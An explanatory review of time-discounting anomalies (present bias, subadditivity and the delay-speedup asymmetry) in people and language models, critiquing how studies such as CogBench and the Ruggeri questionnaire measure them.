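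Even a perfect exponential discounter could get a positive score this way. With δ = 0.8, $600 in a year is worth $480 today, $20 less than the $500. Delaying both payments by ten years shrinks these values to about $52 and $54, a difference of only about $2. A respondent whose strength of preference follows that difference might answer 6 the first time and 4 the second, which the formula scores at 0.33. In the choice model that Ballard and colleagues use for people, the probability of choosing an option depends on this kind of difference. A simple choice between two options avoids the problem if the researchers look only at which option is chosen more often, not by how much.

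Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, reused the items with three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They measured how often a model's answer to the treatment prompt matched its answer to the control prompt. For hyperbolic discounting, the answers matched 42.8 per cent of the time when the prompt encouraged biased thinking and 21.8 per cent when it warned against it. The warning seems to have made the models less consistent. But an exact match on a seven-point scale is a strict test, and a mismatch does not show whether the model moved towards present bias or future bias.

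In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a choice between two options, which is closer to the human test. They gave this choice to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, with 100 runs each at a temperature of 0.5. Their postponed question offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. An exponential discounter would take the $100 only if a payment lost more than 9 per cent of its value for each day of delay, so practically every consistent respondent should wait for the $110.

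Bini and colleagues sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other. Future bias counts as other, since it is neither consistent nor typical of people. The four most advanced large models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, gave no future-biased answers to this pair. Each of them gave mostly human-like answers to between three and five of the six questions about preferences, which include this pair. More advanced and larger models tended to give more human-like answers to such questions, which agrees with Malberg and colleagues' comparisons within the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families.

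Bini and colleagues put both questions in the same prompt and told the model to treat them as completely separate, whereas Malberg and colleagues asked them in separate conversations. A model that sees both questions together can make its answers agree, or it can recognise a famous textbook example and reproduce the textbook answer. Separate conversations prevent the model from comparing the two questions, although it may still recognise each one.

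### Newer models, and other uses of the term

Some recent findings about "present bias" in language models may not concern this anomaly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report "extreme and inconsistent present bias" in Qwen3 models, and find that written reasoning strengthened it in the smaller ones. However, their paired prompts swap the order of the options without moving both dates. A strong preference for early results on such prompts is evidence of impatience, and an answer that changes with the order suggests instability, but neither result establishes a common difference effect.

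Models themselves make a similar mistake. Mazyaki and colleagues offered a model a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a decreasing amount in one week. It took the earlier payment at 17 cents or more but chose to wait at 16, and explained that people balancing time and value often exhibit hyperbolic discounting. But this switch shows only that the payment keeps between 80 and 85 per cent of its value over those three weeks, and an exponential discounter with the same rate would switch at the same point. To show hyperbolic discounting, the model would have had to switch at a different amount when both dates moved by the same interval.

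The scores from 2024 may also be a poor guide to newer models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' paired items to seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a Qwen3 model. The items covered six biases, but not hyperbolic discounting. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, appeared in the human direction. The framing effect averaged 0.41 in the human direction among the 2024 models, but was reversed in all seven models Kraishan tested. Loss aversion was also in the opposite direction in all seven, though less reliably.

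Kraishan also varied how much the models could reason before they answered, and counted the reasoning tokens they used. More reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's overall bias. The reasoning models had no advantage over their non-reasoning counterparts on these items, so showing that a newer model has low present bias would require testing that model on paired questions, with both dates moved.

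## Subadditivity and the length of the interval

The present-bias test compares two waits of equal length. Adding a third question that covers both waits together makes it a test of subadditivity too. The three questions cover months 0 to 12, months 12 to 24, and months 0 to 24. Discounting is subadditive if a payment loses more value in total when the two years are judged separately than when they are judged together, and superadditive if it loses less.

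### A rule that every discount function obeys

Let F(s→t) be the share of its value that a payment keeps when its date moves from month s to month t. For anyone who values payments with a discount function measured from today, F(s→t) = D(t)/D(s). Multiplying the shares for the two years gives

F(0→12) × F(12→24) = D(12)/D(0) × D(24)/D(12) = D(24)/D(0) = F(0→24).

D(12) cancels out, so the rule holds for every discount function. Lena, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter from the present-bias test, and any hyperbolic discounter obey it, but Jonas, in the bottom row of the table, does not.

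| Respondent | 0 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months | Product of the two | 0 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, β = 0.8, δ = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Jonas | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.714 |

The hyperbolic discounter finds $500 now as good as $625 in 12 months, and $625 in 12 months as good as $750 in 24 months. This person gives the same answer when asked to compare $500 now directly with $750 in 24 months. If asked about each year separately, Jonas would want $625 after the first year and $781 after the second, but he would accept $700 after two years if asked about both at once.

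Jonas discounts the two years equally, so he has no present bias, yet no discount function fits his answers. Suppose he can have $500 now, $620 in 12 months or $750 in 24 months. He prefers the $500 to the $620, because 620 × 0.8 is $496. He prefers the $620 to the $750, because 750 × 0.8 is $600. But he also prefers the $750 to the $500, because 750 × 0.714 is about $536, so his preferences are circular. Subadditivity therefore counts against exponential discounting and any other theory in which people value each option separately and choose the one with the highest value.

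People's choices between delayed payments are sometimes circular. *Discounting by Intervals* (Scholten and Read, 2006) describes an experiment by Peter Roelofsma and Daniel Read with four options: 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. In the most common circular pattern, participants chose the sooner option from each neighbouring pair but preferred 10 guilders in seven weeks to 7 guilders in one week.

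### How interval length passes for present bias

The interval-length effect is that people discount longer intervals at a lower rate per month or year, whenever the intervals start. In *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, Read (2001) proposed that this effect could produce the main evidence for hyperbolic discounting, the fall in measured discount rates as delays grow. Read's three choice experiments all showed strong subadditivity but no sign that people discount an interval less when it starts later.

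Read's model makes the discounting depend only on the interval's length, L:

F = e^(−k × L^s), with s between 0 and 1.

If s is 1, the formula gives exponential discounting. If s is less than 1, doubling the interval less than doubles the exponent, so total discounting is lower over a whole interval than over the same interval divided into parts. The table applies the formula to waits that start today, with illustrative values of k = 0.2 and s = 0.5, and L in years.

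| Wait from today | Share of value kept | Implied annual interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.905 | 49% |
| 12 months | 0.819 | 22% |
| 48 months | 0.670 | 11% |

A researcher who saw only these answers would probably fit a hyperbolic curve and might report present bias. But this respondent also wants 22 per cent for a 12-month wait that starts in one year or in five. In the test with $500 and $600, they take the sooner option both times.

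When every wait starts today, a longer wait also ends later, so the effect of its length can't be separated from the effect of when it ends. The falling discount rates that Thaler found in 1981 have this problem. To test for present bias, researchers have to keep the interval's length fixed and move its start, while to test for subadditivity they have to keep its start and end fixed and divide it into parts.

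Scholten and Read think that interval length probably explains most of the falling discount rates in the literature. By their count, the effect of moving the start of the interval appeared in only some studies, while interval length mattered in every relevant study. Their later article, *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (2010), adds that the effect of moving the start appears mostly when questions give delays, such as "in 1 year", and mostly disappears with calendar dates.

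Subadditivity also occurs outside choices between two fixed options. In *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, Read and Roelofsma (2003) asked people to name the amount that would make two payments equally good, and again found strong subadditivity. They also found weak evidence that people became more patient in this task, but thought subadditivity alone might account for all their results.

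### Very short intervals

Scholten and Read suspected that the effect would reverse over short intervals, because one week may hardly feel like a wait. They gave 120 students at the London School of Economics every pair from four options: £500 in one week, £525 in two, £550 in three and £575 in four. Each pair offered about 5 per cent a week. Of the 30 circular patterns they analysed, 12 were superadditive and 5 subadditive. The superadditive students accepted shorter waits one after another but refused a longer wait that combined them. Eight of the 12, for example, would wait from week two to week three and from week three to week four for £25 each time, but would not wait from week two to week four for £50. The evidence is weak: Scholten and Read call the result significant, but its p-value is 0.06. Also, 84 students gave no circular answers, mostly because they always took the sooner option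 or always waited.

A second experiment measured how much more money the students wanted in return for waiting. The computer adjusted the amounts after each choice until the student was nearly indifferent between the two options. The money was hypothetical, though each of the 53 participants received £5. Scholten and Read excluded four who wanted more than 100 per cent interest a week and seven who at least once wanted more for a short interval than for a longer one containing it. The table gives averages for the other 42.

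| Interval | Later sum as good as £500 at the start | Share kept per week |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 to 2 | £542 | 0.92 |
| Week 2 to 3 | £530 | 0.94 |
| Week 3 to 4 | £532 | 0.94 |
| Week 1 to 4 | £679 | 0.90 |
| Week 15 to 18 | £599 | 0.94 |
| Week 1 to 18 | £1,029 | 0.96 |

Compounding the three single weeks at the top turns £500 into about £611, but the students wanted £679 for the three weeks as a whole, so their discounting was superadditive. Over 17 weeks, their discounting was subadditive. At the weekly rate for weeks 15 to 18, the students would have wanted about £1,395 for a 17-week wait, but they wanted only £1,029. Hyperbolic discounting cannot explain this difference, because the long interval also contains the early weeks, which a hyperbolic discounter would discount more heavily.

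The students also discounted early intervals more than late ones of the same length. Scholten and Read therefore built a model with room for all three effects:

F = [1 / (1 + a × u^c)]^(b/a), where u = t_L^w − t_S^w.

Here t_S and t_L are the dates of the sooner and later payments. When w is below 1, a distant week counts for less than a near one. The exponent c makes discounting superadditive over short intervals when it is above 1, and a makes discounting subadditive over long ones. The overall strength of discounting is b. With time measured in weeks, the estimates were w = 0.77, c = 2.07, a = 1.69 and b = 0.25. The model accounted for 99.87 per cent of the variation, but it used four adjustable parameters to fit nine averages.

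Scholten and Read later abandoned this model because it could not explain how the size of the payments affected people's choices. In *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, they propose that people weigh how much more money they would get against how much longer they would have to wait, rather than valuing each option separately.

The same article demonstrates this with a survey of 196 people. Offered $100 in 19 months or $118 in 22 months, 60 per cent took the $100. Offered $100 in 16 months or $136 in 22 months, 62 per cent waited for the $136. Under hyperbolic discounting, someone who won't wait the last three months for an extra $18 should also refuse to wait the previous three months for $18, because discounting is steeper over earlier intervals. Yet many people who refused to wait three months for an extra $18 were willing to wait six months for an extra $36.

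### The 24-month question in the human questionnaire

In the questionnaire by Ruggeri and colleagues, Omar carries $600 over from the first ladder, so the choice he gets is $500 now or $700 in 24 months. The $700 is a return of 18.3 per cent a year, whereas 20 per cent a year would give $720.

Suppose a consistent respondent requires a return of 19 per cent a year. They need $595 to wait 12 months, so they accept $600 for the first year and again for the second. They need $708 to wait 24 months, so they refuse the $700. Accepting each one-year delay but refusing the two-year delay looks like superadditivity. Every consistent respondent who requires between 18.3 and 20 per cent a year gives the same answers.

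The error cannot create false cases of subadditivity among exponential discounters, because any who refuse both halves want more than 20 per cent and will refuse 18.3 per cent too. But it can hide real cases. Someone who wants 21 per cent a year for a 12-month wait and 19 per cent a year for a 24-month wait is subadditive, but refuses all three offers and looks consistent. The item therefore biases the test against finding subadditivity, and the bias grows with the carried value.

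| Carried value | Two equal steps lead to | Amount offered for 24 months | Annual return: 12 months | Annual return: 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $505 | $510.05 | $510 | 1% | 1.0% |
| $510 | $520.20 | $520 | 2% | 2.0% |
| $550 | $605 | $600 | 10% | 9.5% |
| $600 | $720 | $700 | 20% | 18.3% |
| $750 | $1,125 | $1,000 | 50% | 41.4% |

As with present bias, if researchers compare answers only at the carried value, subadditivity can appear only in people who refused every offer on the ladder. Those people probably see the bottom row, where the tilt is largest.

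These faults make the human rate of 10.7 per cent hard to interpret, and noise makes it harder. Three questions with two options each have eight possible patterns of answers, so someone who answers by tossing a coin will refuse both halves and accept the whole one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent.

A better version would use fixed amounts that compound correctly:

- $500 now or $600 in 12 months;
- $600 in 12 months or $720 in 24 months;
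- $500 now or $720 in 24 months.

Only three options appear in these questions, so circular choices are inconsistent however much the respondent values each sum. Researchers would need to repeat the questions at several rates of return, since someone who wants far more or far less than 20 per cent will give the same answer three times.

### Is the anomaly a mistake?

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) argue that these patterns arise mostly because it is difficult to work out what a delayed payment is worth. Doing so requires combining an amount, a delay and a discount rate. People who find this hard use rough rules and respond too little to the length of the delay.

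Suppose someone's correct shares are 0.80 after one year and 0.64 after two. If they are unsure and move each answer halfway towards a default of 0.60, they give 0.70 and 0.62. Multiplying two separate one-year answers gives 0.49, far below the 0.62 for the full two years. The answers are subadditive, although the person's preferences are exponential.

To test this, Enke and colleagues designed problems with the same arithmetic but no waiting. For example, participants valued $50 shrunk by 4 per cent 12 times and paid immediately, as the counterpart to $50 in 12 months. The correct value is $30.64, whatever a person's attitude to time. All 500 participants answered both kinds of problem in random order. The subadditivity questions covered either 0 to 4, 4 to 8 and 0 to 8 months, or 0 to 6, 6 to 12 and 0 to 12 months, and the problems without delays had matching numbers of shrinking steps.

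In the problems participants saw first, implied annual discounting was 7.6 percentage points lower over a whole delay than over its two halves. In the shrinking problems, which involved no delay, the difference was 9.9 points. Participants' answers to the two kinds of problem had a correlation of 0.34. When the researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrinking problems, they obtained a β of 0.85, which would normally count as present bias, although nobody had to wait.

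Two further experiments measured cognitive uncertainty, a person's own estimate of the chance that their answer misses their true valuation. One asked 645 participants about hypothetical money. The other gave some of its 500 participants real food-delivery vouchers that became valid on the chosen date. In both, less certain people gave more subadditive answers. Enke and colleagues write that people who reported no uncertainty showed no subadditivity, but their regression supports this only for the vouchers. With hypothetical money, the estimated effect was still 3.6 points for people who were fully certain, compared with 8.6 points for all participants.

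Another 302 participants saw either the amounts or the dates written as arithmetic problems, with $40 appearing as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12". They had 25 seconds to answer. Subadditivity roughly doubled, to about 17 points. This supports the account, but the arithmetic and the time limit were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The results for present bias were different. When Enke and colleagues moved both dates later by the same amount, implied annual discounting fell by 3 to 4 points in the standard questions but rose by about 4 points in the shrinking problems. Cognitive uncertainty made no clear difference. Complexity therefore does not explain this effect. The researchers recommend measuring present bias for money by moving both dates, rather than inferring it from the shape of a curve.

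The shrinking problems differ from real delays because they give participants the exact number to multiply by, whereas a person thinking about next year's money may not multiply anything. Similar errors may have different causes, and a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Some of that correlation may come from the answer format. Participants chose from lists of amounts that fell from the full later payment to $2, and someone who is unsure may switch near the middle whether the question is about months or shrinking steps.

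Scholten and Read's finding of superadditivity over single weeks is also awkward for the account. If people react too little to the length of an interval, they should discount more in total over three separate weeks than over one three-week wait, but Scholten and Read's students did the opposite. Enke and colleagues' subadditivity questions used intervals of four months or more, so they provide no evidence about intervals of a few weeks.

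### Subadditivity in language models

No published study seems to report how often a language model is subadditive. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, includes the question about $500 now or $700 in 24 months, but the answer disappears into the overall discounting score. (Its item labelled "delay-length asymmetry" is about bringing a payment forward.)

Other studies of models use waits that all start today. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compares $1,000 now with sums due in 1 to 60 months, and *EconEvals* (2025) compares $100 now with sums due in one month, six months, one year and five years. These questions can show how much a model discounts each delay, but not whether a falling discount rate reflects the distance from today or the length of the wait.

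A test on models would also need to check that their choices vary sensibly with the delay. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models' willingness to wait did not vary with the delay and the size of the premium in the orderly way that discounting requires. A model that ignored the dates and chose the later sum whenever it was at least 30 per cent larger would look strongly subadditive. It would choose $500 over a later $600, and $600 over a later $720, but it would choose a later $720 over $500.

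At the other extreme, a model might calculate the annual return on each offer and compare it with a fixed rate. It would pass the version with $720. In the version with $700, if its fixed rate were 19 per cent, it would accept both halves but refuse the whole because of a flaw in the question.

Arithmetic problems without delays could help explain any subadditivity that appears. A model that can write out its working should have no trouble reducing $50 by 4 per cent 12 times. If it did this correctly but still discounted two separate years more than the same two years together, difficulty with arithmetic would be an unlikely cause, and imitation of human answers would be more plausible. The arithmetic may be too hard for a model that has to answer in a single token, as it was for many of the human participants.

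## Delay-speedup asymmetry: one trade described in two ways

The tests for present bias and subadditivity change the dates of the payments. The delay-speedup test keeps both dates and both amounts, and changes only which payment the respondent starts with:

- $500 now, or wait 12 months for an additional $100;
- $600 in 12 months, or give up $100 to have the money now.

Omar, whose carried value is $600, sees two questions in the questionnaire by Ruggeri and colleagues. The first uses the delay wording, in which a person due to receive $500 today can postpone it for a reward. The second uses the speedup wording, in which a person due to receive $600 in a year can bring it forward at a cost.

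### Why both wordings should get the same answer

Both questions offer $500 in month 0 or $600 in month 12. Anyone with a discount function compares 500 with 600 × D(12), so they wait if D(12) is above 0.833 and take the $500 if it is lower. This calculation doesn't depend on which payment the person expected. Lena, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, values the $600 at $432 today and takes the $500 under either wording. Jonas, whose subadditive answers fit no discount function, values it at $480 and does the same.

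The asymmetry is a problem for every theory in which only amounts and dates matter, whatever shape its discount function takes. Loewenstein and Prelec called it "a classic framing effect, which is inconsistent with any normative theory".

In the anomalous pattern, a person chooses the sooner option in the delay wording and the later option in the speedup wording, and so turns down the change both times. The reverse pattern is just as inconsistent: the person chooses the later option in the delay wording and the sooner option in the speedup wording, and so accepts the change both times.

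The two questions match only if the respondent understands when the $100 changes hands. A respondent who reads the $100 in the speedup wording as a bill due in a year would compare $600 today, minus $100 in month 12, with $600 in month 12. With D(12) at 0.85, the first option is worth $515 today and the second $510, so they would take the money now. In the delay wording, the same person would wait, because $510 is more than $500. Their answers would show the reverse pattern even though their preferences are consistent. Stating the resulting amount ("receive $500 today instead") prevents this misreading.

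### The first experiments

The asymmetry comes from *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice* (Loewenstein, 1988), which describes three experiments on immediate and delayed consumption. The first measured people's preferences by three methods that framed the same final outcomes differently. Standard discounting predicts similar results from all three methods, but the results differed. The third experiment used real choices.

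In the best-known example, reported by Frederick and colleagues, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Loewenstein and Prelec report that, for real rewards, people wanted two to four times as much to accept a delay as they would give up to avoid the same delay.

People may also give prices like these because they understate what they would pay and overstate what they would accept, as they might when bargaining. This explanation applies less to the choice between $500 and $600, because the respondent does not name a price.

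### The reference-point account

Loewenstein and Prelec explain the asymmetry with loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than gains of the same size. On their account, people treat the payment they expect as a reference point, so receiving it on time feels like neither a gain nor a loss. Giving it up feels like a loss, and the payment they get in exchange feels like a gain.

Suppose a respondent has D(12) = 0.8 and weighs losses 1.1 times as heavily as gains. In the delay wording, giving up $500 today counts as a loss of $550 and receiving $600 in a year counts as a gain of $480, so they keep the $500. In the speedup wording, giving up the $600 in a year counts as a loss of $528 (1.1 × $480) and receiving $500 today counts as a gain of $500, so they wait for the $600. With this small degree of loss aversion, everyone whose D(12) is between about 0.76 and 0.92 shows the anomaly.

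Scholten and Read (2013), in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, point out that the account makes implausible predictions when loss aversion is stronger. They imagine someone who finds $100 today as good as $150 in a year when no payment is expected, and who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. To give up an expected $150 in a year, this person would need 0.67 × 2.5 × 150, or $251.25, today, and so would refuse an offer of $200 today instead. In the $500 and $600 pair, the same degree of loss aversion would produce the anomaly in everyone with D(12) above a third.

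Scholten and Read think the mistake is to treat missing out on money as if it were paying money. They cite Richard Thaler's example of a man who would not mow his neighbour's lawn for $20, but mows his own lawn, which is the same size, rather than pay the neighbour's son $8 to do it. Paying $8 evidently bothers him more than missing out on $20.

### Query theory

Loss aversion describes how people weigh the options but not what they think about as they choose. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, offer an explanation based on memory, which they call query theory. People ask themselves why they should take the money now and why they should wait, one question at a time, starting with the option they already expect. Recalling reasons for that option makes reasons for the other harder to recall, so the expected option ends up with more support.

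In the first experiment, 176 volunteers chose when to receive an Amazon gift certificate. Half chose between $50 that day and a larger certificate in three months. The other half chose between $75 in three months and a smaller certificate that day. One participant, selected in advance, would really receive a certificate. Before choosing, everyone typed their thoughts, and later they marked which thoughts favoured having the certificate that day.

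Participants in the delay condition discounted more. Their answers imply that a payment keeps 34 per cent of its value over a year, compared with 57 per cent in the speedup condition. At these rates, over the three months used in the study, participants in the delay condition would want about $15 extra to postpone $50, while those in the speedup condition would give up only about $10 to receive $75 sooner. The lists of amounts do not seem to have caused the difference, since someone who switched in the middle of either list would have treated $50 now and $75 later as equally good.

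As the theory also predicts, reasons for taking the certificate at once came earlier in the delay condition than in the speedup condition, and made up a larger share of all thoughts (39 per cent compared with 28 per cent). But when Weber and colleagues controlled for the number and order of these thoughts, the estimated effect of the wording fell only from 0.34 to 0.26, which left most of it unexplained.

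People might also choose first and then list thoughts that justify the choice. The second experiment, with 112 new volunteers, therefore controlled the order in which they listed reasons. Half listed reasons for the expected option first, as people tend to do, and the other half listed reasons for the alternative first.

| Order of reasons | Share kept over a year, delay | Share kept over a year, speedup |
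|---|---|---|
| Expected option first | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Alternative first | 0.41 | 0.48 |

When participants listed their reasons in reverse order, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. But it did not change direction, as it should have if only the order of the reasons mattered. Weber and colleagues suggest that participants had already begun thinking in the usual order before they followed the instructions.

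A third experiment measured how readily the reasons came to mind. After choosing, participants saw short sentences and indicated as quickly as they could whether each was a reason for a decision like theirs. Those in the delay condition were faster to recognise reasons for having the certificate now, and those in the speedup condition were faster to recognise reasons for waiting. The task avoids asking people to explain themselves, but it came after the choice, so the choice itself could have brought the matching reasons to mind.

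### Payments show the opposite pattern

If people prefer to keep whatever date they expect, the asymmetry should reverse for bills. A person due to pay today should offer little to postpone the payment, while a person due to pay in a year should want a large reduction to pay today. The delay wording would then produce less discounting than the speedup wording.

Uri Benzion and colleagues found this reversal in 1989, and Marjorie Shelley found it again in 1993. The table gives their average discount rates, as summarised in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (Appelt, Hardisty and Weber, 2011).

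| Study | Gains, delay | Gains, speedup | Payments, delay | Payments, speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzion and colleagues | 27% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Shelley | 20% | 15% | 11% | 18% |

Benzion's participants were students who had taken courses in economics or finance, so familiarity with discount rates does not seem to prevent the asymmetry.

Appelt and colleagues repeated the comparison with 607 American adults, each of whom saw only one wording. The gains were gift certificates like those in the 2007 experiments and the payments were parking fines, all hypothetical. They measured discounting by k, the rate in the hyperbolic formula. For gains, k averaged 1.29 in the delay wording and 0.99 in the speedup wording. For fines, it averaged 0.00 in the delay wording and 0.58 in the speedup wording. At these averages, a participant facing a $50 fine today would pay nothing extra to postpone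 it for three months, but one facing a later $75 fine would want about $10 off to pay it three months early.

The result for gains is weaker than it looks, because a tendency to switch in the middle of the list could account for part of the difference. The lists covered slightly different amounts, so someone who switched exactly in the middle would have a k of 1.2 in the delay wording and 1.0 in the speedup wording. This tendency cannot explain the result for fines, where the difference was larger and in the opposite direction.

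The evidence for query theory is weakest for fines. Accounting for participants' thoughts removed most of the effect of wording for gains, but for fines it reduced the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.26. In a second study, people listed reasons in either the usual or the reverse order. Reversing the order shrank the difference in k from 0.63 to 0.08 for gains, but only from 0.48 to 0.24 for fines, with 33 to 41 people in each condition. Appelt and colleagues excluded 55 per cent of the people they recruited for this study, mostly for failing an attention check. They report a similar but weaker pattern when they include people who did not take the study seriously.

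### Losing time instead of money

Scholten and Read propose that people react to the change in timing rather than to giving up the payment they expected. When a parcel due today is delayed until next month, the customer is annoyed and wants compensation. If a parcel due next month can arrive today, the reference-point account implies that the customer also feels a loss, because they give up the parcel they expected next month. Scholten and Read find it implausible that anyone would be frustrated when something good comes early.

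In their model, waiting longer for something good is a loss of time and getting it earlier is a gain of time, and people weigh the loss more heavily. From one set of choices, they estimate that lost time counts 1.62 times as much as it would under neutral wording, and gained time 0.72 times as much. Suppose someone values a year's wait at $100 under neutral wording. Ignoring the model's adjustment for the size of the payments, they would want $162 to postpone receiving $500 by a year, but would give up only $72 to receive $600 a year early. They would therefore refuse to wait a year for an extra $100 and also refuse to give up $100 to avoid the same wait, which is the delay-speedup asymmetry.

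Those choices came from 298 Portuguese residents. Each person saw one wording (neutral, delay or speedup) and chose between fixed amounts, so nobody had to name a price. The table gives the percentage who chose the later gain, calculated from the odds that Scholten and Read report.

| Options | Neutral | Delay | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| €85 now or €115 in 6 months | 42% | 35% | 59% |
| €55 now or €180 in 2 years | 49% | 44% | 65% |
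| €430 now or €575 in 6 months | 48% | 50% | 59% |
| €280 now or €895 in 2 years | 79% | 74% | 71% |

The asymmetry appears in the first three rows but not in the last, where slightly more people waited in the delay wording than in the speedup wording. No one answered both versions, but the first row still gives a range for how common the anomaly could be. If the two groups were alike, 65 per cent of people would take the €85 in the delay wording and 59 per cent would wait in the speedup wording, so between 24 and 59 per cent would show the anomaly by doing both.

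Scholten and Read compared the time-based model with models based on giving up an expected payment. They fitted each model to all but one data point, predicted the missing one, and repeated this for every point. The time-based model predicted best in all three of their data sets, including the published results of Benzion and colleagues. For the Portuguese choices, where each model had six adjustable parameters for 24 data points, its typical error was only slightly lower than that of the next-best model (0.40 compared with 0.43). They did not include query theory in the comparison, though it could also apply if losing time brings certain reasons to mind first.

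### Asking one person both questions

In most of these experiments, each participant saw only one wording. Appelt and colleagues chose this design partly because the order of the questions affected the answers in a pilot study where the same people answered both. Someone who recognises the second question as a repeat of the first may give the same answer again.

Ruggeri and colleagues needed both answers from each person to count individual anomalies, so they put two other questions in between and randomised which wording came first. The separation makes it harder to copy the earlier answer, though two short questions may not be enough for people to forget it. If everyone saw the delay wording first, researchers could not distinguish the effect of the wording from the effect of having already answered a similar question. Random order avoids this problem and also lets them compare only people's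 first answers, which recreates the design with one wording per person.

The published rate of 29 per cent could still reflect an order effect, despite the random order, because it compares the speedup question with the first ladder, which always came first.

The ladder's wording is also neutral. People choose between two dated payments without being told which to expect, so the published rate does not measure the full contrast between delaying and speeding up. In Scholten and Read's four pairs of gains, the speedup wording raised the share of people who waited by an average of 13 percentage points over the delay wording, but by 9 points over the neutral wording.

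### Adapting the test for a language model

As in the present-bias test, a language model should get the two questions in separate conversations. Both questions at the start of this section name the expected payment first, so a model that always picked the first option would take the $500 in the delay wording and wait for the $600 in the speedup wording. It would show the anomaly every time, so half of the prompts should name the alternative first. A neutral version in both orders would show how much the order matters when neither payment is the expected one. Scholten and Read took a similar precaution with people by reversing the options in their neutral wording.

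The experiment that reversed the order of reasons is easy to adapt for a model that writes out its reasoning. The prompt can ask the model to list its reasons for waiting before its reasons for taking the money, or the other way round, and the researcher can check whether it complied. If reversing the order removed the asymmetry, the written reasons would probably be part of the cause. Weber and colleagues' explanation for people may still not apply, because the model can refer back to everything it has written in the conversation, while people have to recall their reasons from memory. If a model shows the asymmetry when it answers in a single token, the order of written reasons cannot be the cause, because the model has not written any.

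## CogBench: the questions as prompts, the score and the results

In 2024 Julian Coda-Forno, Marcel Binz, Jane Wang and Eric Schulz gave language models the 61-country questionnaire, including both wordings of the delay-speedup question. The questionnaire is one of seven tasks in *CogBench*, their benchmark of psychology experiments, and most of the others are games about learning, exploration or risk. The preprint covers 35 models and the published version 40. The seven tasks produce ten measures of behaviour, but the discounting questionnaire contributes only one, the 0 to 19 score that Ruggeri and colleagues devised for people.

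### How a model takes the test

Each prompt contains a question about which of two options the model prefers, lists them as Option 1 and Option 2, and ends with the words "I prefer option", so the model only has to add a number. The benchmark allows one token for the answer and sets the temperature to zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried prompting for step-by-step reasoning, but only with five models and on two other tasks.

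Most tasks in the benchmark generate new problems at random and repeat them up to 100 times per model. The discounting questions are fixed, and an identical prompt at temperature zero should get an identical answer, so the researchers ran them only once per model. Each model's discounting result therefore comes from a single path through 10 to 13 questions. Fixed questions are also more likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues count random generation among the benchmark's protections against this, and the discounting task is the only one without it.

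Within a ladder, the prompt keeps the earlier questions and the model's answers. People remember their earlier answers too, but language models learn to continue text, so two answers of "I prefer option 1" in the prompt may make a third "1" more likely. Three identical answers lead to an end of the ladder, so this tendency would make a model look more extreme.

The preprint shows the four later questions on their own, although its general description includes adding the model's past behaviour to the prompt. If the ladders stay in the context, the prompt for the last question can contain 12 of the model's own answers, which is quite different from asking each question in a separate conversation.

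### The ladders as printed

The preprint's appendix includes an example of each ladder. The table compares the amounts that follow the first answer with those in the human questionnaire.

| First question | Answer in the example | Next later amounts in *CogBench* | Next later amounts for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive $500 now or $550 in 12 months | Later | $600 | $510 |
| Receive $5,000 now or $5,500 in 12 months | Sooner | $5,100, then $5,050 | $6,000, then $7,500 |
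| Pay $500 now or $550 in 12 months | Pay now | $510, then $505 | $510, then $505 |

In all three examples, the later amount falls after Option 1 and rises after Option 2. This is correct for payments, because a smaller future bill might persuade someone who has just chosen to pay now to wait instead. It is backwards for gains, because someone who has refused $5,500 has no reason to accept $5,100, and someone who has accepted $550 will surely accept $600.

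These are only examples, and the program that ran the tests may have used the correct amounts. The code is public, so anyone who reuses the benchmark can check the direction of the ladders first. The direction matters because a backwards ladder cannot find the point where a respondent switches. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.85 refuses $550 but accepts $600, and should score 3 out of 5 on the first ladder. On the printed version, this respondent would refuse $550, $510 and $505 and score 5. A respondent with δ = 0.95 should score 2, but would accept $550, $600 and $750 and score 0. Every consistent respondent would score 0 or 5 on both ladders for gains, and differences between models would look larger than they are.

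The appendix also lists the large-gains ladder before the payments ladder, whereas people answered the payments ladder second. If the models saw the questions in the printed order, they answered two very similar ladders in a row.

### The four later questions

The printed versions of the later questions correspond to a carried value of $600, apart from one amount.

| Question | Option 1 | Option 2 |
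|---|---|---|
| Present bias | $500 in 12 months | $600 in 24 months |
| Subadditivity | $500 now | $700 in 24 months |
| Delay | $500 now | $500 in 12 months plus an additional $99 |
| Speedup | "Wait 12 months to receive 600 dollars now" | Pay $100 and receive the $600 now |

Coda-Forno and colleagues label the last question "delay-length asymmetry", but it is the speedup question from the delay-speedup pair. The benchmark therefore tests the same five anomalies as the human questionnaire.

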